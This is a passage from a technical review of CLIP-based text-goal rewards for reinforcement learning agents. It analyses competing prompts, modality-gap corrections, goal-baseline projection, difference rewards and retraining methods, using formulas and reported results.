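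In Minecraft, the competing prompts are usually other tasks, but a picture of a cow a few metres away fits "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" about equally well. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) found that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the target animal is in view, regardless of how close the agent is to completing the task. When they trained agents to hunt a chicken with rewards from the original MineCLIP, the agents tended to keep looking at the sky, and none succeeded.

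They kept the reward formula and changed the encoder. During training, they sometimes paired a video clip with the wrong text if the target looked small, so that the similarity would rise as the agent approached. Together with cleaner training data, this raised the success rate for hunting a chicken from 0% to 26%, and for hunting a cow from 12% to 40%. The 12% is far below the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues report for the same task and reward formula, so the rest of the training set-up must matter a great deal too.

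In autonomous driving, the goal is hard to put into a prompt because "safe driving" covers many different scenes, while a collision is easy to describe. Huang and colleagues discuss LORD, a method that drops the goal sentence and rewards the agent only for low similarity to an undesired state such as a crash. They argue that this gives too little guidance, because the agent learns what to avoid but not what to do. *DriveMind* (2025) criticises the softmax with distractor prompts because matching a description doesn't establish whether a manoeuvre is physically feasible.

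Researchers still choose most competing prompts by hand or take them from a list of tasks. Baumli and colleagues left generating them with a language model to future work. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) wrote theirs by hand and suggest learning the prompts from the environment's record of collisions.

### Using one softmax for both reward and penalty

Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated racing cars with four sentences about desirable states and four about dangerous ones. If one softmax covers all eight, the probabilities of the two groups add up to 1, so a frame's danger score is 1 minus its reward. This prevents a car driving fast near a barrier from scoring high on both, or a parked car from scoring low on both. They therefore score each group separately by adding 1 to its average similarity and dividing by 2. On the hardest track, the average return was 63.9 with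 separate scores and 21.6 with the shared softmax, while the collision cost was about the same (30.9 and 32.4).

These returns are probably a poor measure of how well the cars drove. The CLIP bonus is 0.1 times the score at each of 1,000 steps, so a constant similarity of 0.25, which becomes a score of 0.625, adds 62.5 to the return whatever the car does. Agents trained without CLIP had returns of about 1. If the reported returns include the bonus, as seems likely from these numbers, separate scores did better mostly because they added a larger offset. The objection to the shared softmax is still valid for tasks where reward and danger can rise together, but this comparison isn't evidence that it hurts performance.

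### Saturation

At a temperature of 1/100, the softmax reward is sensitive only when the scores are close. Raising the goal's lead from 0 to 0.01 increases the reward by 0.23, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the reward by only 0.004. The reward also barely changes when the goal is far behind, so an agent in a state unlike the goal gets almost no signal when it makes progress. Near a tie, the softmax magnifies nuisance variation as much as signal. If noise shifts the lead by 0.01 in either direction, the reward for a tied frame varies between 0.27 and 0.73.

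Tetteh and Fleming apply a confidence gate to the CLIP scores. The gate is a similar function of the lead, and they found that it saturated in the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Its median value there was between 0.93 and 0.98 out of 1, so it let nearly every frame through and no longer distinguished clear frames from ambiguous ones. They consider this one of two reasons why their method didn't reduce severe collisions in that setting.

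A higher temperature widens the sensitive range but shrinks the differences between rewards. At 1/20, a lead of 0.03 gives a reward of 0.65 instead of 0.95. Using $\log p$ as the reward helps when the goal trails by a wide margin, because $\log p$ rises by about 1 for every 0.01 that the lead improves, while $p$ stays close to 0. It still flattens out once the goal is well ahead. Because $\log p$ is never positive, the agent may also learn to fail early if the episode can end in failure, as it would if too large a constant were subtracted from the reward.

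## Subtracting means and projecting embeddings

Rescaling and competing prompts both start from similarities that CLIP has already computed. Other corrections change the image and text vectors before computing their similarity. Most were designed to close the modality gap, and researchers have tested them mainly on classification and search. When the goal sentence is fixed, some of them make no important difference, and others amount to comparing the goal with a second sentence.

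### Four operations that remove a gap

Sharma and Saxena separate four operations that earlier work had often treated as one. The first three use the gap direction $v$, which points from the text centroid towards the image centroid. An embedding's position along $v$ is its dot product with $v$, which on COCO averages about +0.39 for images and -0.43 for captions.

| Operation | What happens to an embedding $z$ |
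|---|---|
| Fixed offset subtraction | Subtract the average position of its modality along $v$, the same amount for every image (or every text) |
| Projection | Subtract its own position along $v$, which leaves $z - (z \cdot v)\,v$ |
| Projection with rescaling | Project, then divide by the remaining length, $\sqrt{1-(z\cdot v)^2}$ |
| Full mean-centring | Subtract the whole centroid of its modality, then rescale to length one |

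Images still differ in their positions along $v$ after subtracting a fixed offset, but not after projection. Full mean-centring also changes other directions, because the image and text centroids share a large component unrelated to the gap.

Sharma and Saxena applied all four to CLIP and SigLIP embeddings in three kinds of task: classification, where the model picks a label for an image; standard retrieval, where it ranks captions for an image or images for a caption; and mixed retrieval, where it ranks images and captions together in one index. The table shows the change from unmodified embeddings. Mean recall averages the shares of queries whose correct answer appears in the top 1, top 5 and top 10 results. The mixed score ranges from 0 to 1.

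| Operation | Classification accuracy (percentage points) | Mean recall, standard retrieval | Ranking score, mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset subtraction | -2.06 | -0.069 | +0.132 |
| Projection | -2.13 | -0.071 | +0.135 |
| Projection with rescaling | -9.14 | -0.143 | +0.122 |
| Full mean-centring | +2.47 | -0.014 | +0.169 |

All four methods greatly improve mixed retrieval and hurt standard retrieval. In classification, three of them lower accuracy and full mean-centring raises it. The size of the remaining gap doesn't predict these effects. Subtracting a fixed offset and projecting with rescaling both shrink the gap, but projecting with rescaling lowers classification accuracy by more than four times as much.

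The modality gap ruins the ranking in an index that mixes images and text, so almost any operation that brings the two sets of embeddings closer together helps. In a larger set of tests, projection raised the score from 0.0002 to 0.216 and full mean-centring raised it to 0.242, while removing a random direction left it at 0.0002. GR-CLIP, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 for searching mixed collections, also subtracts each modality's mean, and Sharma and Saxena treat it as a strong version of full mean-centring.

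Full mean-centring preserved less of the original order among items of the same modality than projection did (a rank correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.90), although it damaged standard retrieval far less.

In classification, the model compares one image with several sentences. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the fixed offset from the image only, which lowers each label's score by the offset times that label's position along $v$. Labels at different positions along $v$ therefore gain or lose relative to one another. This changed 27% of predictions. About 7.8% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by two points.

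Full mean-centring subtracts the image centroid, which lowers each label's score by its average over all images. A label that scores high on every image loses that advantage. This may be why accuracy rose, since removing the advantage should help when the labels are about equally common, as they are in most of the test sets.

Projecting out $v$ hurts standard retrieval because an item's position along $v$ carries some information about which item is the right answer. Subtracting a fixed offset on both sides removes almost as much of that information. Rescaling then does further harm because it divides each candidate's score by a different number. Sharma and Saxena raised the candidate's remaining length to a power calculated from the geometry, which brought mean recall from 0.707 back up to 0.844, slightly below the 0.851 of the unmodified embeddings. To first order, this power roughly restores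 the term that projection removed.

They also predicted how the four operations would affect a CLIP-like model with a different architecture on three tasks, before running it. Ten of the twelve predicted gains and losses had the right sign, but the sizes were often wrong, and the predicted ranking of the operations was right on only one task.

### Shifts, shared subspaces and robustness

Liang and colleagues' shift moves image and text embeddings along the gap vector and rescales them. They also tested it on five tasks with CLIP's ViT-B/16, and for each task they report the gap size that worked best.

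| Task | Original gap | Best gap | Better with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 90.1 | 90.8 | larger gap |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs) | 66.6 | 67.4 | smaller gap |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.1 | 56.5 | smaller gap |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.9 | 54.0 | larger gap |
| HatefulMemes | 58.0 | 58.1 | larger gap |

Only EuroSAT gained more than a point, and choosing the best gap size after looking at the scores makes every row look better than it should. It is more useful to know that the best direction for changing the gap varied. Increasing the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the rate of offensive labels on photographs of faces for all seven racial groups (from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces, the group with the highest rate). Making the gap very small increased crime-related labels.

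In October 2025, Yi and colleagues compared a shift of this kind with two other corrections. One, an idea from Schrodi and colleagues, deletes the few coordinates that make up most of the gap vector. The other, Yi and colleagues' own shared-space projection, assumes that images and texts occupy different but overlapping subspaces, projects both onto the overlap and rescales them. Under the idealised conditions of their theorem, each image's embedding then equals its caption's. For real CLIP embeddings they had to estimate the overlap, which had 212 dimensions on COCO. The table shows the angle between the centroids and the zero-shot accuracy of ViT-B/32.

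| Correction | CIFAR-10: angle | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ImageNet: angle | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7° | 89.0% | 71.0° | 63.3% |
| Shift | 7.0° | 81.0% | 51.7° | 60.4% |
| Deleted coordinates | 72.5° | 14.9% | 69.7° | 49.5% |
| Shared-space projection | 5.4° | 86.4% | 50.4° | 62.5% |

Unmodified CLIP was the most accurate in both cases and on CIFAR-100. Shared-space projection closed the gap about as far as the shift did while losing less accuracy. Yi and colleagues think it brings no gain because their theorem assumes that similarities among images follow the same pattern as similarities among texts, which isn't true of CLIP.

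Dhimoïla and colleagues report that removing the single-modality features found by their sparse autoencoder closes the gap without harming performance. Their retrieval results only partly support this, since the loss in recall was about 0.02 or less for five of the six models but 0.125 for the smallest CLIP. They also ran these tests on embeddings rebuilt by the autoencoder, which had already lost some information before the features were removed.

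A correction could improve robustness as well as accuracy on clean data. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Naparstek and colleagues (2026) prove that retrieval results become less consistent under small changes to the embeddings as the gap grows, and they therefore call the gap a bug. A post-processing step that takes little compute improved this consistency with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. They also tested more realistic disturbances, such as storing embeddings at lower precision and rephrasing the text, but describe those experiments as only a hint of what the method can do. Rephrasing is relevant to text goals because two people may describe the same pose in different words.

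### The same operations with a fixed text goal

All of these results come from classification or retrieval, so applying them to a reward takes a derivation. A text-goal reward is $x \cdot g$, where $x$ is the embedding of the current frame and $g$ that of the goal sentence. Only $x$ changes during training. If a correction subtracts a fixed vector from every image, the reward changes by a constant. If it projects the images onto some subspace, the result is the same as projecting $g$ once and leaving the images alone. Without rescaling, every correction above except the autoencoder's therefore gives

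$$R'(s) = x(s) \cdot g' + \text{constant}$$

for some new goal vector $g'$.

| Correction, without rescaling | New goal vector $g'$ | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract an offset or centroid from the images only | $g$ | Adds a constant |
| Subtract the text offset along $v$ | $g + 0.43\,v$ | Removes most nuisance variation along the gap direction |
| Project out the gap direction | $g - (g \cdot v)\,v$ | Removes all variation along it |
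| Subtract the text centroid $\mu_y$ | $g - \mu_y$ | Removes each frame's similarity to the average sentence |
| Project onto the shared subspace with a matrix $P$ | $Pg$ | Ignores the parts of an image outside that subspace |

Moving only the image embeddings towards the text embeddings closes the gap but, as the humanoid example showed, raises every reward by the same amount. A learner that struggles with a large constant in its rewards would do slightly worse.

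Moving the text does change the reward. In the earlier example, a frame that lay 0.02 further towards the texts for some irrelevant reason gained about 0.009. After subtracting the text offset, it gains only 0.02 times the goal sentence's deviation from the average text, or 0.0004 if that deviation is 0.02. In Liang's shift, each modality moves by half the gap, or 0.41, and this benefit comes from moving the text.

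Retrieval scores can't show whether this benefit outweighs the loss of useful information for frames of a single robot. A designer could check by computing the EPIC distance on a few labelled frames, with and without the correction.

#### Mean-centring as a comparison with an average sentence

Subtracting both centroids and multiplying out gives

$$(x - \mu_x)\cdot(g - \mu_y) = x\cdot g - x\cdot\mu_y - \mu_x\cdot g + \mu_x\cdot\mu_y$$

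The last two terms don't depend on the state, so mean-centring scores each frame by its similarity to the goal sentence minus its similarity to the average embedding of many captions. This average acts like a competing prompt.

If every frame of the humanoid has a similarity of 0.15 with the average caption, the kneeling frames score 0.10 and the others 0.07 after subtraction (leaving out the constants). A robot that stands still then collects 70% of the return of one that kneels, compared with 88% under the raw reward, but the difference between the two kinds of frame is still 0.03. The main benefit of the subtraction is that it removes the advantage of frames that match all captions better than other frames do.

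COCO captions describe kitchens, buses and giraffes, so their mean embedding is a poor baseline for a robot. Subtracting it removes what all captions have in common but leaves "a humanoid robot" in the goal vector. The designer could instead subtract the mean embedding of sentences about the robot in many different poses, which requires no images. This also cancels most of the shared wording, and the remaining vector points from robot poses in general towards kneeling. As with any competing prompt, the agent can still raise its reward by reaching states that resemble the average sentence less, without resembling the goal more.

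#### When the image centroid matters

Subtracting the image centroid from each frame lowers each sentence's score by that sentence's average over the frames. The centroid drops out only when a reward scores a single goal sentence, because every frame's score then shifts by the same amount. Rewards that pick the best of several sentences, or pass their scores through a softmax, are a form of classification, and for these the subtraction removes any constant bias towards particular sentences.

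Subtracting the mean image embedding might help with the autonomous-driving reward in *VLM-RL*, where the sentence about a collision usually scored higher than the one about a clear road. Subtracting a centroid computed from ordinary driving frames would make the two scores equal on average, without requiring any picture of a collision. For the humanoid, a centroid computed from frames of random movement would do the same for "kneeling" and "standing".

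Full mean-centring raised classification accuracy by 2.5 points, while subtracting only the centroid's part along $v$ lowered it by 2.1. This is a reason to subtract the whole centroid, but neither result comes from frames of a single environment, where the effects may differ in size.

Centring the images also makes it easier to reuse a success threshold across goals. Each goal's average score over the sample becomes 0, so ordinary frames no longer pass the threshold just because one goal's sentence scores 0.02 higher on every frame.

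#### Rescaling adds a factor that depends on the state

Rescaling breaks the rule that a correction only replaces the goal vector. After projection, the reward becomes

$$\frac{x_\perp \cdot g_\perp}{\sqrt{1-(x\cdot v)^2}\,\sqrt{1-(g\cdot v)^2}}$$

where $x_\perp$ and $g_\perp$ are the parts of $x$ and $g$ off the gap direction. The factor for the sentence is constant, but the one for the image changes from frame to frame. With COCO's average positions, the two factors together stretch the difference between kneeling and not kneeling from 0.03 to 0.036. They also magnify frames by different amounts. Two frames at positions 0.37 and 0.39 with the same numerator would differ in reward by about 0.004.

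After mean-centring, each frame's score is multiplied by an image factor equal to one over the frame's distance from the image centroid. Frames that look like the average image are closer to the centroid, so their scores, positive or negative, are magnified more. With CLIP's centroid for ordinary photographs, a frame whose similarity to the centroid is 0.50 gets a factor about 10% larger than one at 0.45. If the centroid is computed from the robot's own frames, the distances are much smaller, and the frames nearest the average can get very large factors.

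A reward doesn't need unit-length vectors, so the simplest remedy is to skip the rescaling. The retrieval results also support this, since rescaling after projection doubled the loss in mean recall.

#### Noise in the image embedding

The new goal vector $g'$ also suggests why a smaller gap could make scores more robust, in line with the theorem of Chowers and colleagues. If rendering adds random noise to the image embedding, equally strong in all directions, the noise in the reward is proportional to the length of $g'$. That length is 1 for the raw reward, about 0.90 after projecting out the gap direction, and about 0.70 after subtracting the text centroid.

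If kneeling frames and other frames don't differ along the removed part, the signal stays the same while the noise falls by 10% or 30%, but if they do differ, some of the signal is lost too. The theorem is about the order of search results, so for agents this is still a prediction.

### Goal-baseline projection

Rocamonde and colleagues proposed a correction specifically for rewards, called goal-baseline regularisation. Besides the goal sentence, it uses a baseline sentence that describes the scene in its default state. For the humanoid, the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline to the goal is meant to represent what has to change, and anything else in the picture is treated as a distraction.

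Let $b$ be the embedding of the baseline and $L$ the line through $b$ and $g$. With $\text{proj}_L x$ for the point on this line nearest to the image embedding, the reward is

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L x + (1-\alpha)\,x - g\big\|^2$$

The strength $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the formula reduces to the raw similarity, because half the squared distance between two unit vectors is 1 minus their cosine. At 1, the formula depends only on the image's position on the line.

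#### What the formula does

Write $d = x \cdot g - x \cdot b$ for the goal's lead over the baseline. At full strength, the vector from $g$ to the projected image lies along the line, so its length is the size of $(x-g)\cdot(g-b)$ divided by $\|g-b\|$. Multiplying out the product gives $d - (1 - g\cdot b)$, and the reward is

$$R_1(s) = 1 - \frac{\big(d - (1 - g \cdot b)\big)^2}{2\,\|g-b\|^2}$$

The projected reward depends on the frame only through $d$. If $g \cdot b = 0.9$, then $\|g-b\|^2 = 0.2$. A lead of 0 then gives a reward of 0.975 and a lead of 0.03 gives 0.988, so a difference of 0.03 in the lead becomes a difference of 0.013 in the reward. For small leads, the reward rises by about half as much as the lead, however similar the two sentences are.

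The same algebra gives a simple result for strengths between 0 and 1:

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)^2\, x\cdot g + \big(1-(1-\alpha)^2\big)\,R_1$$

The reward is a weighted average of the raw similarity and the fully projected one, and the weight on the raw similarity falls quickly as the projection strength increases. At a strength of 0.5, it is only 25%. The table applies the formula to the humanoid, assuming that all frames have a similarity of 0.22 with "a humanoid robot". The last column shows how much an ordinary frame's reward changes if different lighting raises its similarity to both sentences by 0.01.

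| Strength $\alpha$ | Ordinary frame | Kneeling frame | Difference | Effect of the lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.492 | 0.516 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.017 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.013 | 0 |

Goal-baseline projection removes nuisance variation, but it also raises the offset and narrows the reward band. With full projection, a robot that stands still receives 99% of the return of one that kneels. Projection is therefore the wrong correction for a low or narrow reward, although subtracting a constant from the result and dividing by a scale would fix both the offset and the band.

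For small leads, the formula is close to a multiple of $x \cdot g - k\,x\cdot b$ plus a constant. The strength sets $k$, the amount of the baseline sentence to subtract, which is 0 at a strength of 0, about 0.2 at 0.2, 0.6 at 0.5, and 1 at full strength. A softmax with the baseline as its only competitor also depends on $d$ alone, so it ranks frames in the same order as the fully projected reward, but at CLIP's temperature it gives 0.50 and 0.95 instead of 0.975 and 0.988.

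The two orders can differ when the lead is large, because the projected reward peaks at $d = 1 - g\cdot b$, the lead the goal sentence would have, and then falls. With $g \cdot b = 0.9$, the peak is at 0.10, which few frames would reach. If the baseline and goal sentences were much closer, with $g \cdot b = 0.97$, the peak would be at 0.03, so a frame with a lead of 0.06 would get the same reward as one with no lead.

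#### Evidence from labelled frames

Rocamonde and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the reward and human labels of kneeling frames, for four CLIP models and a range of correction strengths. The correction improved the reward for all four models, though more for the smaller ones, and most intermediate strengths did better than either 0 or 1.

Because EPIC distance ignores offset and scale, the improvement must come from less nuisance variation relative to the signal, as the formula predicts. Intermediate strengths did best, which suggests that some of the information that distinguishes kneeling frames lies outside the line between the two sentence embeddings. Rocamonde and colleagues had anticipated this, so they treated the strength as a setting to tune.

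#### Evidence from trained agents

The clearest evidence for the correction comes from MountainCar. The goal sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and the baseline was "a car in the mountain". In the version with realistic textures, the smoothed reward curve followed the slope of the hill at high strengths. This shape is good for learning because the reward increases with each bit of height the car gains. The plots rescale the curves to run from 0 to 1, which hides how narrow the reward range becomes.

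Agents reached the top of the textured hill at most strengths but never learned the task with the plain drawing, so projection couldn't make up for images that CLIP represents poorly.

The main humanoid experiments didn't use the correction, and they produced perfect scores on five of eight tasks. Rocamonde and colleagues later tried it on the three poses that had failed (arms crossed, hands on hips and standing on one leg), training agents at strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A strength of 0.2 did about as well as no correction, and higher strengths did worse.

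They suggest that the correction may be less useful for large CLIP models, which fits the EPIC results, or that its improvement may be too small to show in the final behaviour. A thorough study would have needed too much human labelling.

The formula suggests that the reward's scale could also explain the worse training, even if the correction improved the reward's ranking of frames. At a strength of 0.6, the difference between goal frames and others would fall to about half its raw size, and the offset would rise from 0.22 to about 0.85. All the humanoid runs shared one set of learning settings, so if the researchers passed the projected reward to the learner unchanged, the agents had a weaker signal on top of a larger constant. Repeating the runs with the projected reward rescaled to a fixed range would separate the effect of scale from the effect of ranking.

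### Rewarding the change instead of the state

In tests by Cui and colleagues, the method that scored best for written goals compares the change in the image with the change in the text, which cancels the image and text centroids. Its reward is the similarity between $x - x_0$ and $g - b$, where $x_0$ is the embedding of the first frame and $b$ is the embedding of a description of the starting state.

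Multiplying out the plain dot product shows how little is new here:

$$(x - x_0)\cdot(g - b) = d - d_0$$

The difference reward is the goal's current lead over the baseline minus its lead in the first frame, $d_0$, which is constant within an episode. If every episode starts from the same picture, the reward is the ordinary lead with the same offset removed each time. Subtracting $d_0$ helps more when the starting pictures vary, for example when the camera or lighting changes between episodes, because it removes a bias that differs between them.

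Taking the cosine instead of the dot product changes the reward more. Dividing by the length of $x - x_0$ leaves only the direction of the change. Suppose kneeling moves the image embedding a distance of 0.3 and raises the lead by 0.03. With $g \cdot b = 0.9$, the cosine is about 0.22. If the robot bends its knees slightly and the embedding moves a tenth as far in the same direction, the lead rises by only 0.003, but the cosine is still 0.22, so the agent gets no extra reward for finishing the movement. Near the start of the episode, where $x - x_0$ is almost zero, tiny changes in the picture can also change the cosine a lot. The unscaled dot product avoids both problems.

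The penalty in *Reward-Zero* for resembling the first frame looks similar but makes the reward more sensitive to a frame's position along the gap direction. This is because it subtracts a multiple of $x \cdot x_0$ from the reward, and the first frame lies on the image side of the gap while the goal sentence lies on the text side. With a penalty weight of 1, a frame that lay 0.02 further towards the texts would gain about 0.016 in reward, compared with 0.009 without the penalty. The penalty may still be worthwhile if it stops the agent from standing still.

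#### Image editing

Image editing uses difference rewards more often, because an editor always has a starting picture and usually a description of it. In *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing*, Zhang and Chen (2026) list three ways to score an edit with CLIP: the plain similarity between the picture and the target text, a directional similarity that compares the change in the picture with the change in the text, and a contrastive difference. They used a contrastive reward.

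At each of the 28 steps in which a generator turns noise into a picture, their method estimates what the finished picture would look like and adjusts the unfinished one to raise the edit reward. It trains no agent. A second reward measures how close the result stays to the original, and the method corrects the picture whenever this reward falls below a limit. On PIE-Bench, a set of real photographs with requested edits, the method had the highest similarity between the whole picture and the target text (28.6, against 27.6 for the next best method). That measure favours methods that optimise a CLIP score directly, as this one does. It came third on similarity within the region that was supposed to change.

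The experiment more relevant to rewards removed the limit on how far the picture could drift from the original. Updates that followed only the edit reward raised it fastest but severely damaged the resemblance. A contrastive CLIP score therefore still needed a separate constraint to prevent damage that it didn't measure. Replacing the CLIP score with either of two scorers trained on human preferences gave a similar balance between editing and preservation. Zhang and Chen's main comparisons don't test the contrastive reward against the directional or the plain one, so they can't show that comparing changes is better than scoring the final picture.

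Dhimoïla and colleagues studied a related use of text differences, in which the text changes the image's embedding directly. They added the embedding of the text "is not red but blue" to that of a picture of a ruby, and used the sum to search for a picture of a sapphire. The sum was far from any real image embedding, because the text embedding also contains features that only texts have. Keeping only the features that images and texts share brought the sum closer to real image embeddings for all six models, and it didn't reduce search performance on FashionIQ, a benchmark of requests to change a piece of clothing.

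A difference reward should suffer less from text-only features. If images don't vary along a feature, $x - x_0$ has no component there, so that part of $g - b$ adds nothing to the dot product. It still lengthens $g - b$, which lowers every cosine for that goal by the same factor. Some goals would therefore score lower than others only because their wording includes more that a picture can't show.

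## Closing the gap by retraining, or comparing images with images

The corrections described so far leave CLIP's encoders frozen and adjust their output vectors or the resulting scores. Retraining can change which images and sentences get similar embeddings. Several groups have retrained CLIP-like models to shrink the modality gap and mostly succeeded, with mixed effects on classification and retrieval. Another approach converts the goal into an image, so the reward compares images with images.

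### New terms in the loss

CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so it never directly pushes two images apart. Fahim and colleagues added terms that do. Their uniformity term for images is

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \sum_{j,\,k} \frac{e^{-2\|x_j - x_k\|^2}}{N}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of images, and the exponential is largest for pairs that lie close together, so lowering this term spreads the images over the sphere. They used the same term for texts. They also added an alignment term, the average squared distance between an image and its own caption, which pulls matching pairs together. Some of their models also had a cross-modal term that pushes each image away from the captions of other images.

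They cut the shared space of CLIP's ViT-B/32 from 512 dimensions to 128 and fine-tuned the model on COCO for nine epochs.

| Loss | Gap on COCO | Right image ranked first for a caption | Average gap on five classification datasets | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own | 0.66 | 27% | 0.71 | 13% |
| With uniformity and alignment | 0.08 | 25% | 0.53 | 14% |
| With the cross-modal term as well | 0.14 | 27% | 0.59 | 15% |

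The paper's formula squares the distances, so the fall from 0.66 to 0.08 would be from 0.81 to 0.28 in the usual measure. Retrieval hardly changed. Classification improved on most of the five datasets, but from a very low starting point. Yi and colleagues measured 63.3% on ImageNet for the released ViT-B/32, compared with 13% to 15% for the models in this paper. Cutting the dimensions meant replacing the encoders' final layers with random ones, and nine epochs of training on COCO restored little of the original model's classification accuracy.

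The gap also closed much less on pictures from outside COCO, shrinking by only a quarter on the classification datasets, from 0.71 to 0.53. Frames of a simulated robot resemble COCO's photographs even less, so a model whose gap is nearly closed on COCO could still have a large one on the frames used to compute the reward.

Mager and colleagues tested the same terms on a ViT-B/16 that kept its original layers. They compared those terms with a schedule that raises the temperature and with their own loss, xNCE, which is described below the table.

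| Fine-tuning on COCO | Gap | Right image ranked first for a caption | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.5% | 51.9% |
| CLIP's loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 47.9% | 15.5% |
| Fahim and colleagues' terms | 0.12 | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% of pairs exchanged | 0.12 | 75.5% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% of pairs exchanged | 0.05 | 75.4% | 46.3% |

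Here the uniformity and alignment terms lowered ImageNet accuracy by eight points, although they had seemed to help in the original experiment. The results probably differ because this model started with most of its knowledge intact, so it could lose more.

xNCE changes which mismatches the model has to reject. In each batch it exchanges the image and text embeddings of some of the pairs. If it exchanges 1% of them, about 2% of the mismatches become comparisons of two images or two texts. In the released CLIP, two unrelated photographs have an average similarity of about 0.47, while a photograph and its own caption have about 0.30. At a temperature of 0.02, the starting value in these runs, the unrelated photograph would look about 4,900 times as probable as the right caption. The model can reduce this large loss by bringing captions closer to their images.

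Adding a constant to every image-text similarity doesn't change CLIP's loss, but it does change xNCE's, which also includes similarities between images that the constant doesn't affect. Exchanging more pairs narrows the gap further but lowers accuracy.

### Temperature, shared weights and a second round of training

Raising the temperature requires no new loss terms. In *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, Yaras and colleagues tried schedules that rise steadily from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05, and others that alternate between low and high values. Mager raised the temperature much further, to 0.70, which nearly eliminated the gap but lowered retrieval accuracy by 28 points.

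When Yaras and colleagues also removed the step that scales embeddings to length one, the gap grew. Without that step, training can change the embedding lengths, which in effect sets the temperatures, and here it moved them in the direction that widens the gap. Swapping individual entries between the image and text embeddings during training shrank the gap more than swapping entire rows did.

A high temperature makes it easier to identify objects from the embeddings. Mager and colleagues trained linear classifiers to name the objects in COCO's images, and their average precision was 18% on embeddings from the model with the learned temperature and 70% on embeddings from the one with the high temperature. The high temperature probably groups pictures by subject but blurs the differences between pictures of the same subject. A text-goal reward depends on those differences because it has to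 compare hundreds of frames of one robot.

*Mitigate the Gap* (Eslami and de Melo, 2024) introduces AlignCLIP, which shares parameters between the image and text encoders. This should reduce the part of the gap that Liang and colleagues traced to the encoders' separate random initial weights. AlignCLIP also changes the loss to push embeddings of the same modality apart. Eslami and de Melo report a smaller gap and better results on several classification and fine-tuning tests.

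*Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) adds a short training stage between CLIP's original training and any fine-tuning. For each matching pair, the method draws a random reference vector and pulls both the image and the caption towards it. If all the reference vectors come from the same distribution, both modalities move towards that distribution and their centroids get closer. The random targets alone would erase what the model has learned, so training also teaches it to reproduce a mixture of the correct pairings and the predictions of a frozen copy of the original CLIP.

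### A learned matrix for the text embeddings

Another option, which takes much less compute, is to leave CLIP unchanged and multiply every text embedding by a learned matrix $A$. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, did this because CLIP can hardly tell "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere". On rendered scenes with two coloured objects, CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one only 58% of the time.

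Linear classifiers could still name a given object's colour with 96% accuracy from the image embedding alone and 100% from the text embedding alone. The two encoders evidently store colours along different directions, so a dot product between their embeddings misses the match. Koishigarina and colleagues trained $A$ with CLIP's contrastive loss, using captions with swapped words as extra mismatches. It then chose the right caption 95% of the time.

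The size of the gap poorly predicted this improvement. The matrix slightly widened the gap on the scenes of coloured objects but narrowed it on COCO and on two sets of rendered animals. Performance was worse on photographs of single objects, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 56% to 46% when the matrix was trained on COCO.

With a fixed goal sentence, the reward becomes $x(s) \cdot Ag$, so the matrix only replaces the goal vector, as projecting out the gap direction does. Yi and colleagues derive a different matrix, a rotation that maps the texts' subspace onto the images', but it also only replaces the goal vector. A new goal vector can help if the image embedding already distinguishes goal frames from others along some direction that the sentence misses. That direction is hard to find without examples of the goal.

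A matrix trained on colours does not help with every other task. On What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, accuracy was 31% with and without it. Training on spatial examples raised accuracy to 54%. A spatially trained matrix might have helped with the block-stacking goals that raw similarity failed to reward, but someone would first have had to collect images with captions about position.

### Why a smaller gap may not separate the goal states

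A text-goal reward is only as good as its separation of goal frames from other frames, and a smaller gap does not necessarily improve that separation. If retraining raised every frame's similarity to the goal text by the same amount, the gap could shrink while the EPIC distance stayed the same.

The retraining experiments show that the size of the gap and performance can vary independently. Mager's high-temperature model had almost no gap but was much worse at picking the right image for a caption. Koishigarina's matrix enlarged the gap on the coloured objects and made the matching far better. Yi and colleagues argue that performance depends on how well each individual pair aligns, and that the size of the gap matters only when it affects that alignment.

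Uniformity terms could still widen the band of rewards, because spreading the images out increases their total variance. But the extra variance may be along differences in camera angle or lighting, which would increase the nuisance variation too. The models above learned their new geometry from captioned photographs, so nothing in their training made them separate frames of one robot by pose.

Fahim, Mager, Koishigarina and their colleagues evaluated their models on classification or retrieval and didn't train agents with them. A method that learns from the agent's own attempts has been tested on agents.

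### FuRL's two trained heads

Fu and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and trained two small networks, or heads, on top of them, one for the image embedding and one for the sentence embedding. Each head has two layers and outputs 64 numbers, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two outputs.

The heads learn from a ranking loss. For a frame $o^+$ that should score higher than a frame $o^-$, it is

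$$\ell(o^+, o^-) = \max\big(0,\; R(o^-) - R(o^+) + \delta\big)$$

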